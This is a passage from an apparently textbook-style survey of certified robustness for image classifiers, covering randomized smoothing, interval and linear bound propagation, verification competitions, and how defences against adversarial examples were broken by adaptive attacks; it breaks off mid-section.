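Training on random noise does not prepare a network for the worst changes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training, but with attacks on the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for an image x′ near x that maximises

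$$-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\sigma z_i)\Big)$$

where F_y is the probability that the base network gives the correct class and z₁ to z_m are noise samples.

Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm can favor a different attack than averaging the losses. Suppose one attack leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9 on two noisy copies, while another leaves it with 0.3 on both. Averaging the losses favors the first attack, 4.66 to 1.20, because one copy has a very large loss. But the second attack does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because it lowers the correct class's average probability to 0.30, compared with 0.45 under the first. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averaged the losses and found it ineffective.

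In each training step, Salman and colleagues draw one to eight noise samples per image and use them to run up to ten attack steps. They then add the same noise to the attacked image and update the weights on the result. They certify the finished network as before, so the guarantee does not depend on the strength of the training attack.

Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and from 61% to 73% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images, which had also improved ordinary adversarial training that year, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 81%. These certified accuracies were higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' networks kept under actual attack, so robustness itself had improved, not just the provable guarantee. Adversarially training the base network alone gave noticeably weaker certificates.

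At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best of these networks had 63% certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had 70.9% accuracy under PGD at the same radius, but this accuracy was not certified. Attacks on smoothed classifiers also need enough noise samples to be effective. With a single sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than plain PGD on the base network, and it kept getting stronger up to about 128 samples.

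### Certificates for other norms

An ℓ2 certificate also protects against ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most s, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most s√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.3/255. For ImageNet, √d is 388, and the same ℓ2 radius gives 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

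Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, compared with 63.6% for the best deterministic result they cite. The usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and their method certified only 24% of images at 1.75 without extra data. On ImageNet, the usual budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples takes a noise level σ of at least 1.6, and clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

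Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and for some norms they do. Laplace noise gives certificates in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), and a discrete distribution works when the attacker may alter only a limited number of pixels. According to figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), uniform noise does better than Laplace noise in ℓ1. At a radius of 0.5, earlier methods certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise and 60.4% with Laplace noise. Without noise in training, they certified no more than 13% with either kind.

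Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that changing the noise cannot help much for ℓ∞. For example, a base classifier might use only the sum of all d pixel values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ shifts this sum by about σ√d, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker who adds s to every value shifts the sum by sd, which is larger than the noise's shift once s exceeds σ/√d. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian. When the top two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under noise, the bound limits the ℓ∞ radius for any independent noise to at most about three times the radius for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

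In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, from the same month, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the result to noise that is not independent between pixels. Guaranteeing a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to d. They concluded that the noise would eventually overwhelm the image.

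That conclusion is too pessimistic if the extra pixels show the same scene in finer detail. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A photograph with twice the width and height can therefore tolerate twice the σ, which doubles its ℓ2 radius. But √d doubles as well, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Microsoft, where Salman and colleagues worked, likewise reported no substantial gain in robustness from higher resolution. Both impossibility results also concern guarantees that must hold for every possible base classifier, so a method that uses more information about a particular network could do better.

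### Denoising before classification

A base network that has to recognise objects through heavy noise loses accuracy on clean images. Salman and another group showed in 2020 that a separate network could remove the noise first, so that an ordinary classifier could then label the image. Their denoisers were not very good, and the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

Diffusion models turned out to be much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. A diffusion model learns from images of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·z, where α falls as the noise increases. Dividing by √α leaves x plus noise with variance (1−α)/α. For a chosen σ, they therefore find the step at which (1−α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy copy by √α, and ask the model for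 its estimate of the clean image. (The σ here must be on the diffusion model's own pixel scale.)

The diffusion model runs only once on each noisy copy of the image. Running it in many small steps, as is usual, produces sharper pictures, but each step adds new noise, and the model may fill the gaps with details of a different object. A single step gives a blurred but mostly faithful image. Training on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier got 72.3% of images right after denoising by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% for a model trained only at that noise level.

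The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, using each method's best network for that radius. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results come from a classifier they trained briefly on denoised images.

| Dataset | Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 71.1% |
| | 1.0 | 37% | 45% | 54.3% |
| | 1.5 | 29% | 38% | 38.1% |
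| | 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 29.5% |
| | 3.0 | 12% | 20% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 79.3% |
| | 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 65.5% |
| | 0.75 | 32% | 48% | 48.7% |
| | 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 35.5% |

Clean accuracy also improved, from 67% in 2019 to 82.8% for the ImageNet network at a radius of 0.5. Part of the gain came from a classifier trained on extra data, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 after brief training on denoised images.

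The advantage disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model, which tends to generate content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is heavy. Using fewer copies may also have contributed, since they used 10,000 per ImageNet image and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. To certify a radius of 3 with σ = 1, at most 3 of 10,000 copies (0.03%) can be assigned another class, compared with about 100 of 100,000 (0.1%).

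The method is also slow. On CIFAR-10, a fast graphics processor handled 825 noisy copies per second. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took two minutes, and certifying the whole test set would take two weeks. Another sampler, which adds no new noise, raised accuracy on heavily denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

### Developments up to 2026

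*DiffSmooth* (2023) combined the two lines of work by applying diffusion denoising to networks already trained for smoothing. After the denoiser, it added another round of local smoothing to bring the slightly different denoised copies closer together. It certified more images than eight earlier methods.

Researchers have also applied the voting argument to other problems. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomises training labels instead of pixels, to protect against an attacker who corrupts some of the labels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels in the maps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction.

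To reduce the number of network runs, the recent paper *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with calculation. Its method approximates the network near the image by a linear function, works out how the noise would spread through that function, and fits a standard distribution to the resulting class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it achieved higher certified accuracy than conventional smoothing and certified images nearly ten times faster.

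*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses deterministic certificates, which need no sampling. It argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing this risk takes many more samples. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the application, but the claim about samples is overstated. With 100,000 noisy copies of an input, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A more serious obstacle is that any useful certificate needs thousands of runs of the model.

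## Proving robustness by bounding each layer

Deterministic methods certify a network by calculation, without adding noise or voting. They start with the set of all images that the attacker's budget allows and track it through the network layer by layer to compute bounds on the final scores. If these bounds show that the correct class scores highest for every image in the set, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

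In March 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented such work as part of a wider programme. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) compared neural networks with ordinary software, in which a bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification. A specification might require resistance to small changes in the input or agreement with the laws of physics. The programme included searching for violations (including failures of game-playing agents), training networks to meet a specification, and proving that a finished network meets it. Unlike a search, bounding the outputs cannot miss a violation, and bounds that are quick to compute can also be used in training.

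### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every value in the network a lower and an upper limit. With an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value starts in an interval that reaches ε to either side of its original value. Write the centres of the intervals as μ and their radii as r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

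where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new intervals run from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. This is the same calculation that gave the exact worst case for a linear classifier, repeated for every unit in the layer. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the interval. For example, [−0.3, 0.5] becomes [0, 0.5]. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

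After the first linear layer, the limits on each unit are exact. Errors arise when later layers combine units, because the intervals do not record that the units depend on the same pixels. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both lie in [0.4, 0.6] and that two hidden units both compute x₁ + x₂. Each unit then lies in [0.8, 1.2]. If the next layer subtracts one unit from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 0.4] because it allows one unit to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. In a deep network, these errors grow from layer to layer.

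### Training on the worst-case scores

For an ordinary network, interval bounds are often too wide to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training can make them tight. For each training image they construct a list of worst-case scores ẑ, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They then minimise

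$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

where z is the list of ordinary scores, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is at least as large as the loss that any allowed attack can cause.

Early in training, the intervals are so wide that the second term can make training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, while lowering κ from 1 to ½. Their tests showed that the slow increase in ε was necessary.

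They also removed an avoidable error in the last layer by bounding the difference between class scores directly, instead of bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [1, 2], the correct class scores 3h and a wrong class scores 2h. The separate intervals, [3, 6] and [2, 4], overlap, so they do not rule out a win for the wrong class. But the correct class leads by 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1.

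The method is fast, taking 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data on a small MNIST network, compared with 8.5 for seven-step PGD training and 1.5 for ordinary training. The bounds also became tight. At a budget of 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.8% of MNIST test images, and a far slower exact solver raised this only to 92.0%. Results on ImageNet were much weaker. With photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a budget of 1/255, the network had 16.0% clean and 6.1% certified accuracy, while ordinary training gave 51.2% clean accuracy.

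### Linear relaxations

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used tighter bounds that account for how units vary together. The set of final-layer outputs an attacker can reach has a complicated shape because every ReLU can bend it. Wong and Kolter enclosed this set in a larger convex shape whose limits are easier to compute.

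The enclosure treats each ReLU according to the limits on its input z. If z is always positive, the output h equals z, and if z is always negative, h is 0. Neither case adds any error. If z can have either sign, between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the method replaces the bent line with a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With l = −1 and u = 3, an input of z = 0 has a true output of 0. The triangle allows any value up to 0.75, while interval arithmetic allows any value up to 3.

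All the constraints are now linear, so finding the correct class's smallest possible lead is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The limits l and u come from similar programs for the earlier layers, and a large network would need millions of these programs. Wong and Kolter therefore used the dual, a companion problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the smallest lead. A formula gives a reasonable solution in one backward pass through the network.

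CROWN, a 2018 method, works similarly but doesn't use the dual. It places one straight line below each uncertain ReLU and one above, then substitutes backwards until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the pixels. In the earlier example, both hidden units are always positive, so the substitution gives the exact output, (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.

### Exact verification

When intervals or relaxations fail to prove an image safe, the image may be vulnerable, or the bounds may be too loose. Researchers call such methods incomplete. A complete method, given enough time, always finds either a proof or an adversarial example.

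Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier from linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each uncertain ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a), \qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints would reduce to the triangle above.

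With k uncertain units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, although the solver can rule out most of them in groups. The running time therefore depends more on the number of uncertain units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, for perturbations of up to 0.1. The one trained with Wong and Kolter's bound averaged 121 uncertain units per image and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The one trained on PGD examples averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

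Computing the first network's exact robust accuracy, 95.62%, took about ten hours on eight processors. PGD had estimated it at 95.89%, and the best earlier proof had guaranteed at least 94.18%. PGD missed more errors at larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.4, it estimated one network's robust accuracy at 60.8%, but the true figure was 51.0%.

The largest network they verified had 107,496 units, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 test images. An earlier complete verifier could take several hours to check one example on a 300-unit network. However, the large network was also trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and its clean accuracy was only 27%.

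### The limit on relaxations

Wong and Kolter's formula gives up some precision for speed, so a better solution to the same relaxed problem might have come close to exact verification. Salman, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) by solving the relaxed problem optimally, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They also proved that, for ReLUs and most other common units, the dual that DeepMind used for verification has the same optimum and therefore faces the same limit.

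The table gives their bounds on robust accuracy for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, at a budget of 0.1. The first three rows give proved lower bounds, and the PGD row gives an upper bound.

| Method | Network trained on PGD examples | Network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's formula | 28.7% | 81.7% |
| Optimal relaxation | 38.4% | 82.8% |
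| Mixed-integer solver, one hour per image | 65.6% | 85.6% (exact) |
| PGD attack | 84.1% | 86.6% |

On the PGD-trained network, the optimal relaxation certified about ten points more than the formula but 27 points less than the mixed-integer solver, which ran out of time on many images.

These relaxations lose some of the information about how units depend on each other. For example, suppose two units both compute ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1, so their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−1, 1]. The triangles give [−0.5, 0.5], because at z = 0 they allow each unit to take any value from 0 to 0.5, regardless of the other. A complete method handles positive and negative z separately and gets exactly 0, because the units are equal in both cases.

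*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame the limit while still relaxing one unit at a time. The triangle relaxation uses only the total input z to a unit, while the new relaxation also uses the separate values that add up to z. Its fast version proved robustness in more cases than the optimal version of the triangle relaxation could.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

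At large budgets, training with the loose intervals of IBP produced much better networks than training with tighter linear relaxations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), a different team from those behind YOPO and TRADES, combined the two methods in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final scores. It therefore needs CROWN's backward calculation only for the ten classes, whereas ordinary CROWN repeats it for every hidden unit. Training starts with the tighter bound, which makes it more stable, and then usually shifts to plain intervals. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the team kept the tighter bound to the end.

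Each linear-relaxation row in the table gives the higher of two certified accuracies, one from the method's developers and one from Gowal and colleagues' rerun.

| Dataset and budget | Bound used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Linear relaxation | 86.5% | 73.1% |
| | Intervals | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Linear relaxation | 68.3% | 53.9% |
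| | Intervals | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear relaxation | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| | Intervals | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.0% | 33.1% |

Gowal and colleagues told Zhang's team that they had added a PGD training loss to reach the 32.0% for intervals, and that the figure was 27.1% without it. The advantage of CROWN-IBP at 8/255 is therefore larger than the table shows. When Zhang and colleagues tuned both methods to certify 30% of images, clean accuracy was about 55% with CROWN-IBP and 45% with intervals.

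Even the best of these CIFAR-10 networks had much lower clean accuracy than a PGD-trained network, which had reached 87.3% at 8/255. But no attack within the perturbation budget can reduce the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy below 33.1%.

Intervals succeed partly because training adapts the network to whichever bound it uses. Zhang and colleagues tested an interval-trained MNIST network with three bounds at a budget of 0.3. Intervals certified 89.3% of test images, CROWN 34.7%, and Wong and Kolter's bound only 2.2%, although the last two are usually much tighter. This can happen because an interval is sometimes a better bound than a straight line. If a ReLU's input z lies in [−1, 3], CROWN's lower bound on the output h is the line h ≥ z, which allows an output of −1, whereas the interval's lower bound is 0.

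The choice of bound may also affect the weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with the linear relaxation and gradually raised the budget, the weights in one layer did not grow, and they began to shrink at a budget of about 0.2, as certified accuracy fell. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations constrain a network too much at large budgets. This fits the table, where the linear relaxation is competitive only at 2/255, but one layer in one small network is weak evidence.

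### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Limiting the sensitivity of the whole network in advance can also give a deterministic certificate. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than Kd. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a constant for the network, but this is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 59,049. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1. A ReLU already has this constant, and linear layers can achieve it by, for example, using weight matrices that rotate a vector without stretching it.

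Certifying an image then takes a single run of the network. If K = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, a change of length d can reduce the gap between two scores by at most √2·d, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe up to a distance equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. If those scores are 2.0 and 0.6, the certified radius is 0.99. However, a network that cannot stretch distances has difficulty giving very different scores to similar images of different classes. *LipNeXt* (2026), which rejects certificates based on sampling, belongs to this family.

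### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

IBP is still at the core of every recent leading method of certified training for ℓ∞ budgets, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). These methods now also draw on adversarial training, as Gowal and colleagues did when they added a PGD loss. SABR (2023) uses PGD to find a harmful image, then propagates a small box around that image instead of the full set of allowed changes. MTL-IBP (2024) adds up two losses:

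$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}$$

Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives pure adversarial training. Neither this mixture nor SABR's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the attacker's loss. The certificates are still valid because researchers check the trained network with a separate complete verifier.

Comparisons between these methods have been unreliable because each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one choice. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automated search to find the best trade-offs for each method. For most methods, the search found settings that beat the published results on both measures. When every method was tuned equally well, recent progress was much smaller than reported, especially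 at larger budgets. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. The researchers still describe the success of loose interval bounds as surprising.

### Verifiers and the VNN-COMP competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT in a field of 13. It also beat six other tools in 2025.

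The winning tool builds on CROWN, and Huan Zhang, first author on the CROWN-IBP paper, co-leads its team. The tool first tightens the linear bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient steps. If this does not settle the question, it picks an uncertain ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bounds each case again. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or run out of time. This procedure, called branch and bound, can solve the earlier example with two identical ReLUs in a single split. Graphics processors make it fast, and for smaller networks the tool can also use mixed-integer programming.

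In 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind called for public verification tools, some standardisation, and specifications that go beyond small changes to images. VNN-COMP has put some of this into practice. It has common file formats, and its 2025 tasks included networks for aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and database indexing (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

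Network size remains a serious obstacle. The largest network in 2025 was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, but in some of its tasks the attacker could change only one pixel. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 weights each and clean accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10. The attacker's budget for them was only 1/255. The robust Swin-L transformer that Reznik and colleagues tested against attacks has over 2,500 times as many weights as either of them.

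Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks compute with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a network safe while another earned points for an adversarial example just outside those limits. In 2026 the altered input had to respect the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the condition for an error by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had proved the network safe. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

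## How defences were tested and why many failed

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper limit, because the attack may miss harmful changes, as PGD did on the MNIST networks that researchers verified exactly. Different attacks miss different images, so running several gives a lower and more accurate estimate. Suppose two attacks each fool 50 out of 100 images, and 30 images fall to both. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool 70 images, which leaves 30%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. But extra attacks add little if they all fail for the same reason, and around 2019 that reason was often gradient masking.

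### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when harmful changes to an input exist but the network's gradients do not lead an attacker to them. A simple case is a classifier that rounds its scores to whole numbers. The gradient of the rounded scores is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, but small changes can still push an image over the boundary between classes. Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

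Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually don't change the row. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.031. But examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67% in their own tests. Attackers without access to the model therefore did better than those with it, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of PGD training without the encoding.

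BPDA is even simpler against defences that clean up the image first, for instance by JPEG compression. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker computes the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

Defences that make random choices for each input produce stochastic gradients. Before his ImageNet work on denoising, Xie had worked with a different group on a defence that resized each photograph to between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame of 331. This allows 12,528 combinations, and the group considered an attack on large numbers of them computationally impossible. But an attacker needs only a sample of them. Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over several random draws at every step, which favours changes that work for most draws. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the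 network was wrong ten times out of ten. Attackers can also sample the random choices of defences that switch off random units or switch at random between alternative versions of a network's parts.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence chains many computations together, because the chain rule multiplies their derivatives. If each of 100 stages scales the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each scales it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend used an image generator to replace each input with a more probable image nearby, one pixel at a time. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 9%. Defense-GAN, which replaced each MNIST digit with the closest one its generator could produce, held up better, with BPDA succeeding on only 45% of images. But Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's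 own outputs, which even a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged.

### Checks that expose a faulty attack

The guide that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019 includes several tests for recognising an attack that has failed for technical reasons.

| What should happen | Likely error if it does not |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps succeeds at least as often as FGSM | The longer attack is stuck or has a bad step size |
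| Doubling the number of steps changes almost nothing | The attack stopped too early |
| A larger budget makes the attack succeed more often | The attack is searching badly |
| An unlimited budget reduces accuracy to zero | The attack is faulty, since it could swap in a different image |
| Attacks without gradients do no better than attacks with them | The network masks its gradients |
| Random changes reveal no errors that the main attack missed | The main attack is too weak |
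| The attack succeeds when the defence's random choices are fixed | The attack fails for some reason other than randomness |
| The attack succeeds on a similar network without the defence | The attack does not work at all |

Some published claims fail such checks on their reported numbers alone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) cites a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image solid grey. Its developers had presented the same results as evidence against gradient masking. Another defence had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when the attacker could alter 55 pixels, although altering 25 can be enough to change which digit people see.

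The number of steps an attack runs for strongly affects the test result. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, generally need 100 to 1,000 steps to converge, and that attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Limiting the attacker to fewer steps is rarely realistic, because anyone who can compute 100 steps can usually compute 1,000.

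Li and colleagues measured whether an attack had converged. They used the gradient at the attacked image to calculate how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it increased linearly. A value near zero indicates that the attack can raise the loss almost no further. In a TRADES run with masked gradients, this value changed sharply within one epoch while accuracy under PGD barely moved. The measure cannot detect every attack that has not converged, because a gradient of exactly zero also gives a value of zero.

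Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defence could pass every check on their list. They considered it essential to add an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat the particular defence being tested.

### The alternatives to adversarial training

Almost no developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To examine whether this testing was adequate, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas. They substantially reduced the robustness of every one using techniques that were already well known.

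Detectors try to recognise altered images and reject them. Roth and colleagues (2019) added random noise to each image and rejected it if the class scores shifted in an unusual way. This works against standard attacks. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, and noise reduces that confidence. Attacks that seek the smallest harmful change stop just past the class boundary, where noise often changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by altering each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Their attack cut the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to 17%, and to 0% once it also averaged over the noise.

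A set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, looked more promising, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. Its developers had tested it with an attack that raised the score of a wrong class but did not account for the correct class's score, which could rise just as much. An attack that raised one wrong class's score above the scores of all other classes reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% when the detectors were set to reject 5% of clean images.

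Input reconstruction is meant to remove the attacker's changes. ME-Net deletes many pixels at random and estimates the missing values from the rest. With adversarial training, it appeared to keep 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions per step reduced this to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of the same design more than 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak, so the network did not learn from the worst changes.

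Another approach, by Pang and colleagues, altered the training loss so that the network placed images of each class near a fixed point in its output space. The network then classified new images by the nearest point. Converting the distances to class scores typically gave a highest score near 0 and others near −200. The wrong classes therefore had probabilities of around e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanished. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved each image towards the fixed points of the wrong classes. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

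Ensembles combine several networks in the hope that no single change to an input will fool enough of them to produce a wrong answer. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combining weak defences adds little protection. To make the networks more diverse, Verma and Swami (2019) trained each to split the classes into two groups in a different way, so that their combined answers formed an error-correcting code. They reported 57% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. Their implementation took logarithms of exponentials when combining the answers, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations from the attack and changed its loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting every wrong class, with five restarts each, brought it below 5%.

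### A defence built to break gradients

In *k-Winners Take All* (2020), Xiao and colleagues masked gradients on purpose, whereas most defences do so by accident. Each layer of their network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer holds the values 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The output is 5.0, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 5.1, the output becomes 0, 5.1, 0. Small changes to the input can therefore cause large jumps in the output, and the gradient describes only how the output changes over the short distance before the next jump.

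Xiao and colleagues reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They also transferred examples from a separately trained copy and called this the strongest black-box attack, but separately trained networks can differ so much that transfer often fails. They did not try an attack that queries the defended network itself without relying on its gradients.

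Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated and did not improve reliably. When they plotted the loss close to an image, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. They then smoothed out the jumps by using 20,000 random perturbations per image to estimate the average slope over a wider area. Following these estimates for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The defence had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

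### An ensemble tested with too few steps

The second case used only ordinary operations. Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together and rewarded differences in their predictions for the wrong classes, while each network still learned the correct one. An image that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others in the same way. They reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

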